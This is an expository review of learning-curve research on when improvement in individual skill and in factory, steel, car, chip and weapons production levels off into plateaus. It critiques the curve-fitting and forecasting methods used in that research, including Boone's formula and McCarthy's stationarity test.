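Newell and Rosenbloom explained the slow approach to a plateau by "chunking", in which people learn to treat larger and larger patterns as single units. A large pattern occurs less often than its parts, so each new chunk takes longer to learn and is useful less often. Novikov's model has the same feature when a few situations are common and a great many are rare.

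*The Power Law Repealed* (Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort, 2000) reanalysed 40 data sets from 24 experiments, covering 475 people, and fitted each person's curve separately. The exponential fitted better in more than 80% of individual cases, whereas averaging across people favoured the power law. *On the time course of short-term forgetting*, a study of the sense of balance that describes this result, found the same effect in memory. For individuals, the power curve's typical error was on average 31% larger than the exponential's, but the difference was negligible when the researchers fitted one curve to all 921 measurements.

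### An average of three workers

An example with three workers shows how averaging does this. Each takes 100 seconds for the first unit and can never take less than 40. After n units, a worker's time is 40 + 60·e^(−n/k) seconds, where a larger k means slower learning. Ann's k is 10, Ben's is 60 and Carl's is 360.

| Units each has made | Ann (seconds) | Ben (seconds) | Carl (seconds) | Average (seconds) | Fall in the average since the row above |
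|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62.1 | 90.8 | 98.4 | 83.7 | – |
| 20 | 48.1 | 83.0 | 96.8 | 76.0 | 9.3% |
| 40 | 41.1 | 70.8 | 93.7 | 68.5 | 9.8% |
| 80 | 40.0 | 55.8 | 88.0 | 61.3 | 10.6% |
| 160 | 40.0 | 44.2 | 78.5 | 54.2 | 11.6% |
| 320 | 40.0 | 40.3 | 64.7 | 48.3 | 10.9% |
| 640 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 50.1 | 43.4 | 10.2% |

Ann stops improving before unit 80 and Ben soon after unit 320, but the average time for all three still falls by about a tenth with every doubling of units and stays within 2% of a straight line on logarithmic axes. An analyst with only the averages would report a 90% curve with no sign of a plateau and forecast about 35 seconds after 2,560 units. The true figure is 40 seconds, which is the fastest any of the three can ever be.

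The line looks straight because slow learners make up more and more of the people who are still improving. Novikov gives the general result that if learning rates vary across people according to a gamma distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of fast learners), the average share of the gap remaining after n repetitions is exactly (1 + bn)^(−a), where a and b describe the spread of the rates. After a slow start, this average follows a power law, although every individual follows an exponential. Novikov cites support for such a spread in large sets of cognitive data and in older records of assembly times.

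In *Dominant hand, non-dominant hand, or both?*, a small study, trainees in keyhole surgery repeated a hand–eye coordination task 69 times. A single exponential fitted most individual curves best, but the group curves needed two exponentials, one fast and one slow. A researcher who saw only the group curves might infer that everyone learns in two phases.

Averaging can make improvement look steady for only a limited number of doublings. Carl learns 36 times more slowly than Ann, and this spread keeps the average nearly straight for six doublings. A record that stayed straight for twenty doublings would need rates that differed by a factor of at least many thousands, which is implausible among people doing the same job. Such a spread is more plausible among the operations in a complex product, since a riveter may repeat one movement thousands of times per aircraft while an inspector does one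 check.

### Changes of method

Power and exponential curves both assume that a person improves smoothly towards one floor, but individual records often look rougher. In *Plateaus, Dips, and Leaps*, Gray and Lindstedt (2017) re-examined two classic records of individual skill and searched a third statistically for sudden breaks. They proposed that the rough stretches mark times when people may be inventing new methods. Performance dips while a person tries an unfamiliar method, and leaps above the old trend if the method succeeds. A plateau can thus mean that the person has little left to gain from the current method but may still find a better one.

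The largest test of this idea used data from Lumosity, an online brain-training service. In *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, Donner and Hardy (2015) analyzed 25,280 records in which a user had completed one of four exercises at least 500 times. In one exercise, users said whether a symbol matched the one before it, and in another they thought of words that began with three given letters. Each session lasted about a minute. For each exercise, a single power law fitted the average of all users almost perfectly, but two or three power laws in sequence usually fitted an individual's curve better.

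Scores dropped immediately at 78% of the breaks between these pieces. In more than 80% of cases, the new curve overtook the continuation of the old one within 50 sessions. The first piece typically lasted about 125 sessions, spread over two or three months. Later pieces tended to have higher ceilings, although users approached them more slowly. Older users had fewer breaks.

Breaks in the curve affected the fit more than the disputed choice between a power law and an exponential. After allowing for measurement noise, a single power law per person explained 86.0% of the variation in scores, and the broken curves explained 90.7%. When Donner and Hardy built the pieces from exponentials with the same number of parameters as a simpler power law, the two versions explained 90.4% and 90.6%.

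Donner and Hardy inferred the changes of method from the scores and did not observe what users were doing. Forgetting could explain the drops, as they acknowledge, but not why users then did better than before. Their procedure also found false breaks, dividing about 18% of simulated curves made from one smooth power law into more than one piece. People who complete 500 sessions of a voluntary exercise are unusually persistent, and Hardy worked for the company that sells it.

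Some tasks leave more room for new methods than others. *Towards Precise Measures of Individual Performance in Complex Tasks* points out that the smooth laws assume practice alone will bring a person to the limit. That may be reasonable for a simple task with few possible methods, but it fails for video games, which allow many. Among industrial tasks, folding a candy box is probably closer to the first kind, and fitting the wiring in an aircraft closer to the second.

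This makes it risky to estimate a worker's limit from early data. The psychologists Clarke and Hunt recommend fitting a curve with three parameters to repeated measurements: a starting point, a rate of change and an asymptote. This approach suits operator records, and fitting each operator separately avoids the averaging problem. But the asymptote applies only to the method the person is using at the time. A curve fitted to a typical Lumosity user's first 100 sessions would estimate the limit of a method the user was about to abandon.

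When workers change methods, their group's average can show a false plateau. If one assembler gets five seconds faster while another, trying a new grip, gets five seconds slower, their average stays the same.

### From one worker to a factory

A factory's hours per unit combine the work of many people on many operations, so they can follow a straight line on a log-log plot even if individual workers stopped improving long ago. For the same reason, a straight line for a plant does not show whether individuals follow power laws, and exponential learning curves in laboratory studies do not imply that a plant will level off.

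Studies of individual workers are more useful for judging how long practice can account for improvement, which depends on how many repetitions each worker gets. Carl, the slowest learner in the example, comes within two seconds of his floor after 1,280 units, or about 20 working hours. On a short, repetitive job like his, improvement from practice is largely over within the first week. A fitter who installs the same fuel line once per aircraft would need 1,280 aircraft to get the same amount of practice, so the fitter's personal learning could last for the whole production run. Short jobs are not always quick to learn, however. Crossman's cigar makers seem to have improved for about two years on a cycle of seconds.

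Turnover can keep a plant's average time above what its workers could reach, because the plant keeps replacing experienced workers with new ones. Suppose every worker learns at Carl's rate and could reach 40 seconds per unit. If workers leave at random after an average of 720 units, the plant's average settles at 60 seconds per unit once the mix of new and experienced workers is stable. If they stay for an average of 7,200 units, it settles at about 43 seconds. Both plants' learning curves are then flat, but the first plant's average is 50% above the 40-second floor because its workers don't stay long enough to reach it.

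Experiments also leave out much of what determines output at work. Laboratory volunteers and Lumosity users usually try their best, whereas factory workers sometimes hold their output down deliberately. Experimenters use the same task and equipment throughout, while plant engineers keep changing both. If a plant has kept the same people on short jobs for five years and its hours per unit are still falling, repetition by individual workers is unlikely to be the main reason.

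## Records of factory start-ups

A worker who repeats one movement may run out of ways to speed it up within days, but a new factory has much more to improve than its workers' movements. During a start-up, engineers correct designs and tools, managers reschedule the work, and crews learn jobs that may still be changing. Most of the direct evidence for plateaus in industry comes from records of start-ups. Industrial engineers began collecting them in the 1950s, largely because companies needed to know what a product would cost after start-up.

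### Office machines at IBM

Managers at IBM's plant in Endicott, New York, knew that labour hours per machine fell as production continued, but until 1955 nobody had systematically checked whether the decline followed a predictable pattern. Graduate students from Cornell University then studied it under Andrew Schultz, who published an account with R. W. Conway in 1959. According to dos Reis, the group examined one accounting machine in detail and checked the results against samples of other IBM machines. They collected labour hours and production quantities, along with whatever they could find about engineering changes, tooling and staff turnover, to identify what caused changes in hours.

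They concluded that operators' practice at a fixed task contributed negligibly to most manufacturing progress. Changes in tooling, methods and product design, which usually came from managers and engineers, mattered far more. Colasuonno (1967), in *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, a US Air Force thesis, recounts one of their cases, in which a conveyor set the pace of an operation. Labour per unit kept falling after the conveyor's speed stopped changing, because engineers designed some steps out of the job and better quality reduced rework. De Jong's incompressible part would have been a poor guide there, because the work per unit could fall even at a constant machine speed.

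Conway and Schultz never established why the rate of progress dropped suddenly and markedly on some operations, while others improved at a roughly constant rate until the data ended. Such a drop flattens the learning curve but is not necessarily a plateau. The difference between operations counts against plant-wide explanations, such as poor management or low morale, but leaves open whether the slowed operations had reached their own limits or merely lost the engineers' attention.

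IBM's planners still needed a date for the end of a start-up, so by convention they set it at the "ultimate unit", the point at which hours per unit fell by only 2–3% between the first and last units of a month. The Cornell group recommended placing this point 12 months into production for manufactured parts and 18 to 24 months in for final assembly.

A Wright curve with no plateau gives almost the same dates as IBM's. If a plant makes the same number of units every month, the monthly fall in hours per unit on an 80% curve shrinks to 3% after about 10 months and to 2% after about 15. On a 70% curve, which is closer to some assembly work, it shrinks to 3% after about 16 months and to 2% after about 25. IBM's dates therefore fit plants that keep learning about as well as plants that stop. On the 80% curve, hours per unit would fall by another fifth between month 12 and month 24, after the supposed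 end of the start-up.

IBM's use of the ultimate unit built a plateau into every forecast. Estimators first worked out how long a new machine would take to build with all tooling finished and all operators trained. They chose an ultimate unit and a slope by comparing the machine with earlier ones, then drew the curve backwards from that unit. If they expected 10 hours at unit 5,000 and chose an 80% curve, unit 1 came out at about 155 hours. Beyond unit 5,000, the forecast stayed at 10 hours.

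A forecast like this may help cause the plateau it predicts. Colasuonno notes that many in the aircraft industry suspect actual hours drift towards planned hours, because workers do not beat a schedule they can easily meet and get a new one if they cannot meet it. Asher looked for this bias in aircraft records and thought it weaker than most people supposed. But if IBM's foremen treated the horizontal line as a target, hours that settled near it would be weak evidence of what the plant could have done.

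### Steel mills and other machine-paced plants

In two 1966 articles, Nicholas Baloff found steady improvement in machine-intensive production, though many engineers in the 1950s had thought learning curves applied only to work done largely by hand. He also argued that this improvement often ended. Colasuonno reports that 20 of the 28 cases Baloff analysed had two sharply separate phases, a start-up in which productivity rose steadily and a steady state in which it stayed roughly constant. In the other eight, productivity rose until the data ended.

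Baloff measured productivity instead of hours per unit, so his curve slopes upward:

Y = a·X^b

Here Y is an index of productivity, X is cumulative output, a is the index for the first unit, and b is positive. If productivity rises by 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, the time needed per unit falls to 1/1.2, or 83%, of its previous value, which is the same as an 83% curve. The formula describes only the start-up and doesn't give the point at which the steady state begins or the level at which productivity settles.

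Baloff defined the steady state as a phase in which productivity varies unsystematically around an approximately constant level for a considerable time, with no significant change in technology. The definition gives no figure for how constant productivity must be or for how long, so the analyst has to judge. How much this judgment matters depends on the length of the start-up. The table shows the gain that an unbroken curve would bring in the six months after start-ups of different lengths, assuming steady monthly output and a 20% rise in productivity with each doubling of cumulative output.

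| Length of start-up (months) | Expected rise in productivity over the next six months |
|---|---|
| 2 | 44% |
| 12 | 11% |
| 30 | 5% |
| 42 | 4% |

Lager (2012), in *Startup of new plants and process technology in the process industries*, reports that Baloff's 24 steel start-ups took between 2 and 42 months to reach steady state, with similar durations in glass, paper and electrical products. Six level months after a two-month start-up are strong evidence of a plateau, because continued learning would have produced a 44% gain, which is hard to miss. After a 42-month start-up, the expected gain over six months is only 4%, and its absence could easily be noise. The mill would need 42 more level months, instead of six, before the missing gain reached 20%.

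Baloff thought the records of the eight cases without a plateau ended too early to show one. That may be right, but an analyst who believes that improvement never ends could likewise argue that the other 20 might have resumed improving if recording had continued. Those 20 records do at least include an observed change from rising to level. The other eight are consistent with both a later plateau and continued improvement, so counting them as plateaus would assume what the data are meant to test.

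He measures productivity as output per unit of time, so a mill's productivity can reach a plateau while its cost per ton keeps falling along a learning curve. A rolling mill that runs around the clock at its top speed cannot produce much more per hour, but the company may still cut the crew, waste less steel or use less fuel per ton.

Colasuonno complained that Baloff did not explain the steady state, beyond saying that gains would probably stop if production ran long enough. Later work suggests an explanation. Lapré describes a measure of experience, proposed by Mishina, that uses the highest output a plant has ever achieved instead of its cumulative output. The idea is that people learn most when a plant is scaling up, because each higher rate brings new problems. Two studies, of bomber production and tyre-cord manufacture, compared this measure with cumulative output and calendar time,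 and it worked best in both. If this holds for steel, learning should slow sharply when a mill reaches its top rate, which would produce the clean break that Baloff saw in most of his cases. However, two studies are a small basis for a general rule, and neither concerned a steel mill.

### Forecasting the length of a start-up

Baloff had more success in forecasting the slope of a start-up than its end. He found that physically similar steel processes could have quite different curves, even within one plant, so a manager could not just copy the curve of the last mill. But a curve's starting point and its slope were related. Asher had noticed that, among 12 post-war fighter aircraft, those with a higher figure for the first unit had a steeper decline. Baloff found a strong relationship of the same kind in steel and glass, and proposed using a start-up's early productivity to predict its slope.

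If similar mills reach similar productivity after similar amounts of output, a mill that starts lower has to climb more steeply. Estimation error can also make a low start appear to go with a steep climb, because an analyst who draws a line slightly too steep through the later points will also estimate too low a starting value. In either case, a manager cannot tell from the estimated slope when the climb will stop.

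In *Prediction of Plant Startup Progress, Duration, and Lost Capacity* (1981), Robert Henderson forecast how long start-ups would last at plants that cast molten steel into continuous strands. The median start-up lasted 30 months, and two thirds of the forecasts fell within six months of the actual length. Many were far more accurate than the managers' expectations. Forecasts this accurate are useful for planning, but they cover a single technology and fairly similar plants.

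Later steel start-ups were often slow. Lager charts data that the journalist Tom Bagsarian published in 2001 on 11 American steel plants that started up between 1995 and 2000. None reached design capacity within a year, and only one did within two. Bagsarian blamed untried technology and, in some mills, the wrong people in charge, and found that the more new technology a mill installed, the longer its start-up took. Companies that had expected start-up to take a few months were still working on the problems years later.

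Design capacity differs from Baloff's steady state, because a mill's output can level off below its design capacity or keep rising after passing it. Dos Reis reproduces 1958 figures for oil-refinery cracking units from *Profit from the Learning Curve*. A unit one and a half years old was running at about 116% of its design capacity, and a four-year-old unit at about 125%. These are different units observed in the same year, so part of the gap may reflect differences in design.

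The newer record of a mill in Arkansas looks much smoother. The trade-press report *Startup Flows Smoothly at Big River* (Triplett, 2017) quotes Big River Steel executives as saying that their new mill was already running at 80–85% of its rated capacity. They hoped to reach 130,000 to 133,000 tons a month by August, close to the full rate for a mill rated at 1.6 million tons a year. The company gave this account of its own progress at an industry conference, and the account ends before a plateau could have appeared.

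What companies were willing to share has shaped nearly all of this evidence. Companies were willing to give Colasuonno general written material but regarded the details of how they used learning curves as proprietary. The IBM study took place because the company wanted better cost estimates. Dos Reis later analysed 159 start-ups in nine plants in four countries, using data from people in industry whom he could not name. Plants that keep good records and let researchers in may be better run than most, and their improvement may last longer. Trade journalists probably have the opposite bias, since a troubled start-up makes a better story.

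### When the product changes

Productivity can also stop rising because the plant changes what it makes. Baloff (1970), in *Startup Management*, describes the start-up of a temper mill, which gives steel sheet a light final rolling to set its hardness and surface. Productivity rose regularly for seven months, fell in the eighth to about 60% of its previous level, and then recovered slowly. Baloff traced the drop to changes in product specifications and product mix, and used it as an example of how management decisions can disrupt a start-up and cause lasting losses.

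A change in product mix can produce a drop of that size even if the crew makes every product as fast as before. Suppose a mill rolls an easy grade of sheet at 100 tons an hour and a difficult one at 50. It starts by making only the easy grade, then shifts to making two thirds of its tonnage in the difficult one. Now 300 tons take one hour for the easy grade and four for the difficult one, so the average falls from 100 tons an hour to 60.

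A change in product mix alone would make productivity fall at once and stay low until the mix changed back. The slow recovery in Baloff's case suggests that the crew also had to learn to meet the new specifications, although a gradual return to easier products would produce the same pattern. Gradual changes in the mix are harder to notice. If the share of difficult sheet grows slightly every month, output per hour can stay level while the crew gets faster at both easy and difficult grades, just as added features can hide improvement in weapons production.

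In the same article Baloff wrote that most manufacturing ends in a steady state. Plateaus were clear in 20 of 28 cases from machine-intensive plants, but he found less support for them in work with a larger share of hand labour. In 1971 he extended the start-up model to car assembly, clothing manufacture and the production of large musical instruments. The upward-sloping part of the model worked in all three industries, but the cases made it hard to generalise about whether or when a plateau would appear.

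The difference between the two groups makes sense if the plateau in a steel mill comes mainly from the equipment. A temper mill has a top speed, and once the crew can hold it, output per hour can rise very little. Piano assembly has no such speed, and managers can keep changing the sequence of work, the tools and the division of tasks. But Baloff's data are not a direct test of this explanation, because the two groups also differed in products, firms and the measure of cost.

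### A car plant's first year

The early studies mostly recorded hours and output but did not show how the improvement came about. *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, a 2012 working paper by the University of Chicago economists Steven Levitt, John List and Chad Syverson, used much finer data, which tracked defects at one carmaker's assembly plant for a year. According to Chicago Booth, the university's business school, the plant was about to build a redesigned midsize model on a rearranged line with new equipment, and teams had taken over responsibility for tasks from individual workers. The economists left out the first weeks, when the plant built a few prototypes and trained its staff, and began with the first week in which it made more than 100 cars.

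The average number of defects per car fell by more than 80% within eight weeks, but the first shift's defect rate fell by only another 10% by the end of the year. A straight line on logarithmic axes would predict a much larger second fall. If weekly output had been steady, cumulative output would have doubled three times in the first eight weeks, so an 80% fall means about 42% fewer defects with each doubling. At that rate, the remaining defects would have fallen by roughly another three quarters by week 50. Output in fact grew during the year, which changes the exact figure, but the predicted fall would still be much more than 10%.

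About 20% of the stations on the line caused 90% of the defects, but defect rates fell at about the same rate across all operations. The flattening therefore probably didn't come from slow-improving stations making up a growing share of the total. Improvement slowed across the whole line at once, perhaps because the teams had already fixed the easy problems everywhere.

A second shift started seven weeks after the first, and its workers had trained by watching the first shift for a week. They made fewer defects than the first shift from the beginning and throughout the year. They were probably less experienced, since senior workers usually chose the first shift. If the know-how had resided in the first shift's workers, the second shift should have started with a high defect rate and gradually reduced it.

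The plant had a routine for turning workers' know-how into changes to the line. Each team handled five consecutive operations and wrote its problems on a whiteboard. About every two weeks, managers visited and decided with the team on fixes, such as moving tools or regrouping the steps of a job. By the time the second shift arrived, those changes were already in the line. Two other findings also suggest that know-how was not held only by individual workers. Absences raised defects only slightly, and the stations that caused the most trouble on one shift also did so on the other, although different people worked there.

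Know-how built into the layout and the sequence of work should survive turnover. The car plant could lose an experienced fitter and keep most of what the fitter had worked out, so forgetting probably doesn't explain its slowdown. Shared equipment and methods explain why the second shift started well, but not why it remained better than the first.

The know-how was also specific to each car. The plant introduced two more variants on the same platform, several weeks apart. Their body frames and powertrains were similar to the first car's, but their parts and assembly steps differed, so each began with a high defect rate, which then fell quickly. Defects on the cars already in production rose briefly each time, as the plant moved people and attention to the new variant. The pattern resembles Young's theory, in which learning on each product runs out and a new product starts it again. But one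 year is too short to show that learning on the first car had run out, and much of the plant's attention had by then moved to the other two.

Defects are also an unusual measure because they cannot fall below zero and the most common ones are often the easiest to trace, so one would expect a steep fall followed by a long tail. The hours or cost of building a car might have followed a quite different curve. The findings are stronger on where the plant kept what it had learned than on whether its costs reached a plateau.

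### Chip factories

Semiconductor makers face a similar problem during a start-up, when the yield, the share of chips on a finished wafer that work, is often low. Lapré summarises a study by Hatch and Mowery (1998) that separated the effect of cumulative output from that of cumulative engineering, the total effort engineers had put into the process. In the early stages of a process, yields rose with cumulative engineering but not with the number of wafers produced. In more mature processes, both contributed. Introducing a new process disrupted learning on existing ones, much as the new models did at the car plant.

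A level stretch in an early yield chart may therefore mean only that the engineers have moved to the next process. Similarly, hours level off in the search models when a plant stops running trials. The engineers' move should have less effect later, when output itself contributes to learning.

Hatch and Dyer (2004) also found that yields improved more where companies used screening tests for staff and trained them in statistical process control, a method for spotting when a process drifts out of its normal range. Because these practices differed between processes but did not change over time within any of them, the study can help explain why yields improved faster in some processes than in others, but not why improvement in a given process stopped when it did. Yields also cannot exceed 100%, so a process that has reached 95% can gain at most 5 percentage points more, even if its engineers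 still have much to learn about making each wafer more cheaply.

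## Aircraft and weapons production

Most aircraft programmes have a definite end, while steel mills and chip factories can run for decades after start-up. A plant may deliver five aircraft in its first month, hundreds a month at its peak, and fewer each month as orders run out. The US government collects costs and hours for each lot (the units covered by one order), so estimators can follow a design from its first lot to its last. By the 1950s the Air Force had noticed that straight-line forecasts were too low for the later units.

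### Asher's test of the straight line

According to *Cost Estimating Using a New Learning Curve Theory for Non-Constant Production Rates* (2020), a statistical study of American weapons costs, these low forecasts led the Air Force to commission Asher's 1956 RAND report. Asher started from the mathematical point that when parts have learning curves with different slopes, the curve for their total must bend on logarithmic axes. To measure how much the slopes differed in aircraft work, he sorted eleven kinds of manufacturing operation into four groups of shops and examined each group's labour hours. The slopes differed clearly between groups, and the groups' own curves also bent, which he attributed to the mix of operations within each group.

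Colasuonno reports that a straight line was acceptable up to about 300 aircraft for the fighters in Asher's data. A line drawn from unit 100 to unit 1,000 could be more than 25% wrong at unit 1,000, but one drawn from unit 600 would be almost right. The first forecast covers more than three doublings of cumulative output and the second less than one. A modest bend is enough to cause the larger error. If a forecaster expects each doubling to save 20% and it saves 14% on average, hours at unit 1,000 will be about a quarter above the forecast.

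Asher expected the learning curve for total cost to flatten even more than the curve for labour hours. Suppliers will cut their prices only to a point, and he thought it could "hardly be disputed" that materials have a minimum cost. In his figures, materials rose from 10% of production cost at unit 1 to almost 40% at unit 1,000.

Armen Alchian, an economist who also worked for RAND, had studied 22 wartime airframe factories and found no sign that costs stopped falling, though he could not tell whether they would stop at much larger outputs. Asher suggested that the war itself had kept the curves straight. Aircraft makers were changing from small job lots to mass production, and each new method lowered the minimum that hours were approaching, so a curve could look straight. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can observe the minimum until the plant stops changing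 its methods.

The way companies kept records could also make a curve look straighter than it was. Main contractors often did not know how many hours their subcontractors had worked, so they estimated them as a percentage of the total for the aircraft. The estimates then followed the main contractor's curve, whatever the subcontractor's actual hours were. Colasuonno objected to Asher's argument on different grounds, noting that each component's curve is only a best-fitting line through scattered points, so a straight line may still fit the total well even if the components' slopes differ.

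Forecasts were poor even without a bend. Alchian found that a curve fitted to a manufacturer's own past record was wrong by 22% on average. *Projecting Future Costs with Improvement Curves* (Johnstone, 2024) cites a later study by Fox and colleagues, which found errors of about 25% in either direction when estimators used early lots to predict later ones, even under the best conditions. Johnstone attributes these errors mainly to curves that are not straight. A bend as large as Asher's is about the same size as these errors, so it is hard to see in any one programme. But a bend that estimators don't allow for makes every forecast too low, whereas scatter causes errors in both directions.

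### S-shaped curves and the rise at the end

Asher's curve bends one way, but other writers thought aircraft curves bent twice. G. W. Carr argued in 1946 that hours start above the straight line, drop below it, and then reach a stretch of negligible improvement. He attributed the slow start to plants adding crews as they speed up production. A new crew may be on its first aircraft while the original crew is on its fifteenth, so average hours fall more slowly than if all the crews had started together.

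The Stanford Research Institute reached a similar conclusion about early units in 1949 but explained it by experience with previous aircraft. In its formula,

y = a(x + B)^(−b)

B is the number of units of experience that a plant brings from similar products. A plant with B = 10 is already partway down its learning curve when it builds the first aircraft, so its early savings are small. Colasuonno cites a writer who said that the institute had dropped the formula because B was hard to determine for current programmes.

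Later estimators combined B with De Jong's incompressible part, M, to get a formula for the whole S-curve:

y = a[M + (1 − M)(x + B)^(−b)]

If the part of the work that can improve follows an 80% curve, with B = 10 and M = 0.1, doubling output from unit 1 reduces hours per unit by only 2%. The saving rises to 9% for a doubling from unit 10 and 12% from unit 100, then falls to 10% from unit 1,000 and 6% from unit 10,000. An estimator who fits a straight line to the first ten units will therefore forecast too many hours for unit 100, and one who fits it between units 100 and 200 will forecast too few for unit 10,000.

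Colasuonno suspected, but could not confirm, that some manufacturers approximated the S-curve with three straight lines. The first would have a slope of 93–95% while the plant built up production, the second would have a slope of 75–85% at normal rates, and the third would probably be flatter as production wound down.

At the end of a programme, hours may rise. Managers move people to the next product, lots shrink, and those who remain may have to do unfamiliar jobs. Knecht's upturn model allows for this by multiplying Wright's formula by a term that grows with each unit:

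y = a·x^(−b)·e^(cx)

With c positive, hours per unit fall until unit b/c and then rise. The formula reproduces the shape, but it ties the rise to the unit number. If managers cause the rise by winding production down, it should start when they begin to do so, whatever the unit number.

### Boone's formula

Evan Boone, an Air Force captain, looked for a formula in which learning fades gradually without any need to estimate how much of the work is automated. Boone (2018), in *An Analysis of Learning Curve Theory and the Flattening Effect*, made the exponent shrink as output grows:

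y = a·x^(−b/(1 + x/c))

The new parameter, c, sets how quickly learning fades. With a small c, the curve flattens early. As c grows without limit, the formula approaches Wright's.

Boone fitted both formulas to 46 sets of production records for aircraft, missiles and their subsystems. On average, his formula reduced the sum of squared errors, which gives most weight to large misses, by 27%. It also reduced the average gap between fitted and actual cost, measured as a percentage of actual cost, by an average of 17%. Both reductions were statistically significant.

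The averages overstate the new formula's advantage. A curve with three adjustable numbers can pass exactly through three points, and Boone at first accepted any programme with at least three lots. Four entries in his table, including those for the C-5A and C-141A transports, have essentially no remaining error. Without them, the average error reductions fall to about 20% and 9%. To guard against this problem, he reran the analysis on programmes with at least five lots, but the averages he reports cover all 46 entries, which include the B-58 bomber twice with identical figures.

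The formula also has an odd property that matters for long programmes. The exponent shrinks towards zero, and anything raised to the power zero is 1, so in the long run y goes back up towards a, the cost of the first unit. Setting the slope of the curve to zero shows where it turns. The lowest point comes at the unit x for which

x(ln x − 1) = c

Boone's formula reaches its lowest hours per unit at about unit 38 with c = 100 and about unit 867 with c = 5,000. The table compares an unbroken 80% curve with Boone's formula at c = 5,000, both starting from 100 hours.

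| Units made | Unbroken 80% curve (hours) | Boone's formula, c = 5,000 (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22.7 | 23.4 |
| 867 | 11.3 | 15.6 |
| 5,000 | 6.4 | 25.4 |
| 10,000 | 5.2 | 37.2 |
| 100,000 | 2.5 | 83.8 |

Between about unit 500 and unit 1,500, Boone's curve stays within 5% of its lowest value, so it looks like a plateau. After that, it predicts that the plant will lose almost everything it has learned, simply because it has made more units. If y is the cumulative average, as in Boone's definition, the cost of each new unit starts rising earlier, at about unit 370 on the 80% curve in the table, because the average can rise only once new units cost more than the average so far.

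Boone set an upper limit of 5,000 on c because his software required one. Any curve he fitted to falling costs must therefore turn upward by unit 867, even if the programme's costs kept falling. That may be why the new formula had 62% more squared error than Wright's for the F-16C/D, a fighter that American plants built in large numbers. A higher limit would only delay the rise.

### A test on 169 weapons components

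*Cost Estimating Using a New Learning Curve Theory for Non-Constant Production Rates* tested Boone's formula on a larger sample of 169 items that the Defense Department bought between 1957 and 2018. The items included whole aircraft, airframes, electronics, missiles and munitions, and each had at least four lots. The researchers compared the formula with Wright's cumulative average for 140 of the items and with the unit curve for all 169.

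Boone's formula fitted better for about 42% of the items and equally well for about 51%. It fitted worse for the remaining few, which the researchers attributed to the same limit of 5,000 on c. The average reduction in error ranged from 6% to 18.6%, depending on the measure, and was significant in five of the six statistical tests.

But the reductions in error varied widely, with a standard deviation 1.5 to 2.5 times the average. In one programme, the typical error for labour hours fell from 27.2% to 0.5%, while in another the two formulas were equally accurate. An estimator can predict very little about the next aircraft from an average reduction of 10% with a standard deviation of 20%. The researchers concluded that they could not say how much the formula would help or which programmes it would suit.

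In *A New Learning Curve for Department of Defense Acquisition Programs*, Elshaw, Koschnick and colleagues describe the same data and examine the causes in more detail. They found slowing learning rates "present but not pervasive" in the sample, and few of the variables suggested by theory helped explain which programmes slowed down. This makes the formula harder to use for forecasting, because c must be estimated before the later lots are built. An estimator could take c from a similar programme, as with a slope, but nobody has shown that similar programmes have similar values of c.

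Most of the study's data were total costs in dollars. If materials take up a growing share of cost, as Asher found, total cost will flatten even if workers and engineers keep improving at the same rate. Only 28 of the 169 items had figures in labour hours, and the one test that did not show a significant improvement used hours. The study is therefore better evidence that weapon costs flatten than that learning slows down. It also compared how well the formulas fit costs that were already known, and a formula with an extra adjustable number will usually fit known costs better.

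### An estimate for 1,000 vehicles

Boone's formula spreads the slowdown in learning over the whole run. McCarthy instead uses Crawford's unit curve up to a chosen unit and a flat line after it. In his order for 1,000 army vehicles, a plateau starting at unit 50 raised total hours by 57%, from 257,918 to 405,155.

On an 85% learning curve, the first 50 vehicles take about 25,500 hours, and vehicle 50 takes about 400. If improvement stops there, the other 950 vehicles take about 380,000 hours. If it continues, they take about 232,000, with vehicle 1,000 taking 198, and the total for all 1,000 is 257,918 hours. (McCarthy's text gives this total as 215,978 at one point, but his table and his percentage both agree with 257,918.) A plateau from vehicle 100 adds 35.5% to that total, and one from vehicle 250 adds 14.1%.

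McCarthy took his 85% slope from five commercial vehicles, some of which levelled off at around 50 units and others at around 1,000. He set the army vehicle's plateau at unit 201 because the commercial line with the best record had levelled off there. In its steady state, that line took 364 hours per vehicle against an engineering standard of 330, an efficiency of 90.6%. He assumed the same efficiency for the army vehicle, whose standard was 258.75 hours, and got a plateau of 285.6 hours. Working backwards along the 85% curve gave 990 hours for the first vehicle and 302,543 for the whole order. Without a plateau, the same first vehicle and slope would give about 255,000 hours, so the assumed plateau raises the estimate by about 18%. The spread in the commercial plateaus covers the whole range between the two totals.

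### What the stationarity test shows

Because the estimate depends on the plateau beginning at unit 201, McCarthy tested whether hours had levelled off in the commercial line. He divided units 201 to 538 into ten groups and found that average hours stayed roughly constant across them. He then applied the Dickey–Fuller test, which checks whether a series of numbers could be a random walk.

In a random walk, each vehicle's hours equal the previous vehicle's plus a random amount, so an unusually high figure gives no reason to expect a lower one next. If hours vary around a fixed level, an unusually high figure is usually followed by a lower one. The test measures that tendency to fall back, and a result below about −2.9, the usual threshold for a series of this length, rules out the random walk. McCarthy's result was −18.1, and he concluded with high confidence that the line was in a steady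 state.

The conclusion may be correct, but it does not follow from the test. A plant that is still improving is not on a random walk either, because its hours scatter around a falling line instead of a level one. If the vehicles had continued down the 85% curve with the same scatter as before, the test result would have been about −7, which also passes the threshold easily.

The ten averages are better evidence, and a simple trend line would be better still. With a scatter of 14 hours, a line fitted to 338 vehicles would show a total fall as small as about 5 hours. If the 85% curve had continued, the fall would have been about 85 hours. That curve had therefore almost certainly ended, but a gain of 1% over the whole stretch could have gone unnoticed.

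McCarthy's own definition of the steady state has the same weakness. He says it begins when the next unit is as likely to take more hours as fewer. On an 85% curve at unit 500, the next vehicle should take about 0.16 hours less than the last, while chance differences between two vehicles are typically around 20 hours, so the next vehicle has a 50.3% chance of taking fewer hours. No production record could distinguish that from 50%, even though hours per vehicle would still be falling 15% with each doubling of cumulative output.

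The plateau ended at unit 539 with the new machine, and hours levelled off again at a lower figure by about unit 550. No statistical test on units 201 to 538 could have predicted this, because those units were all made under the old process.

### Plateaus that hide improvement

Conversely, a learning curve can level off while learning continues. McCarthy calls these cases false alarms, and several kinds are common in weapons production because the customer and the schedule keep changing.

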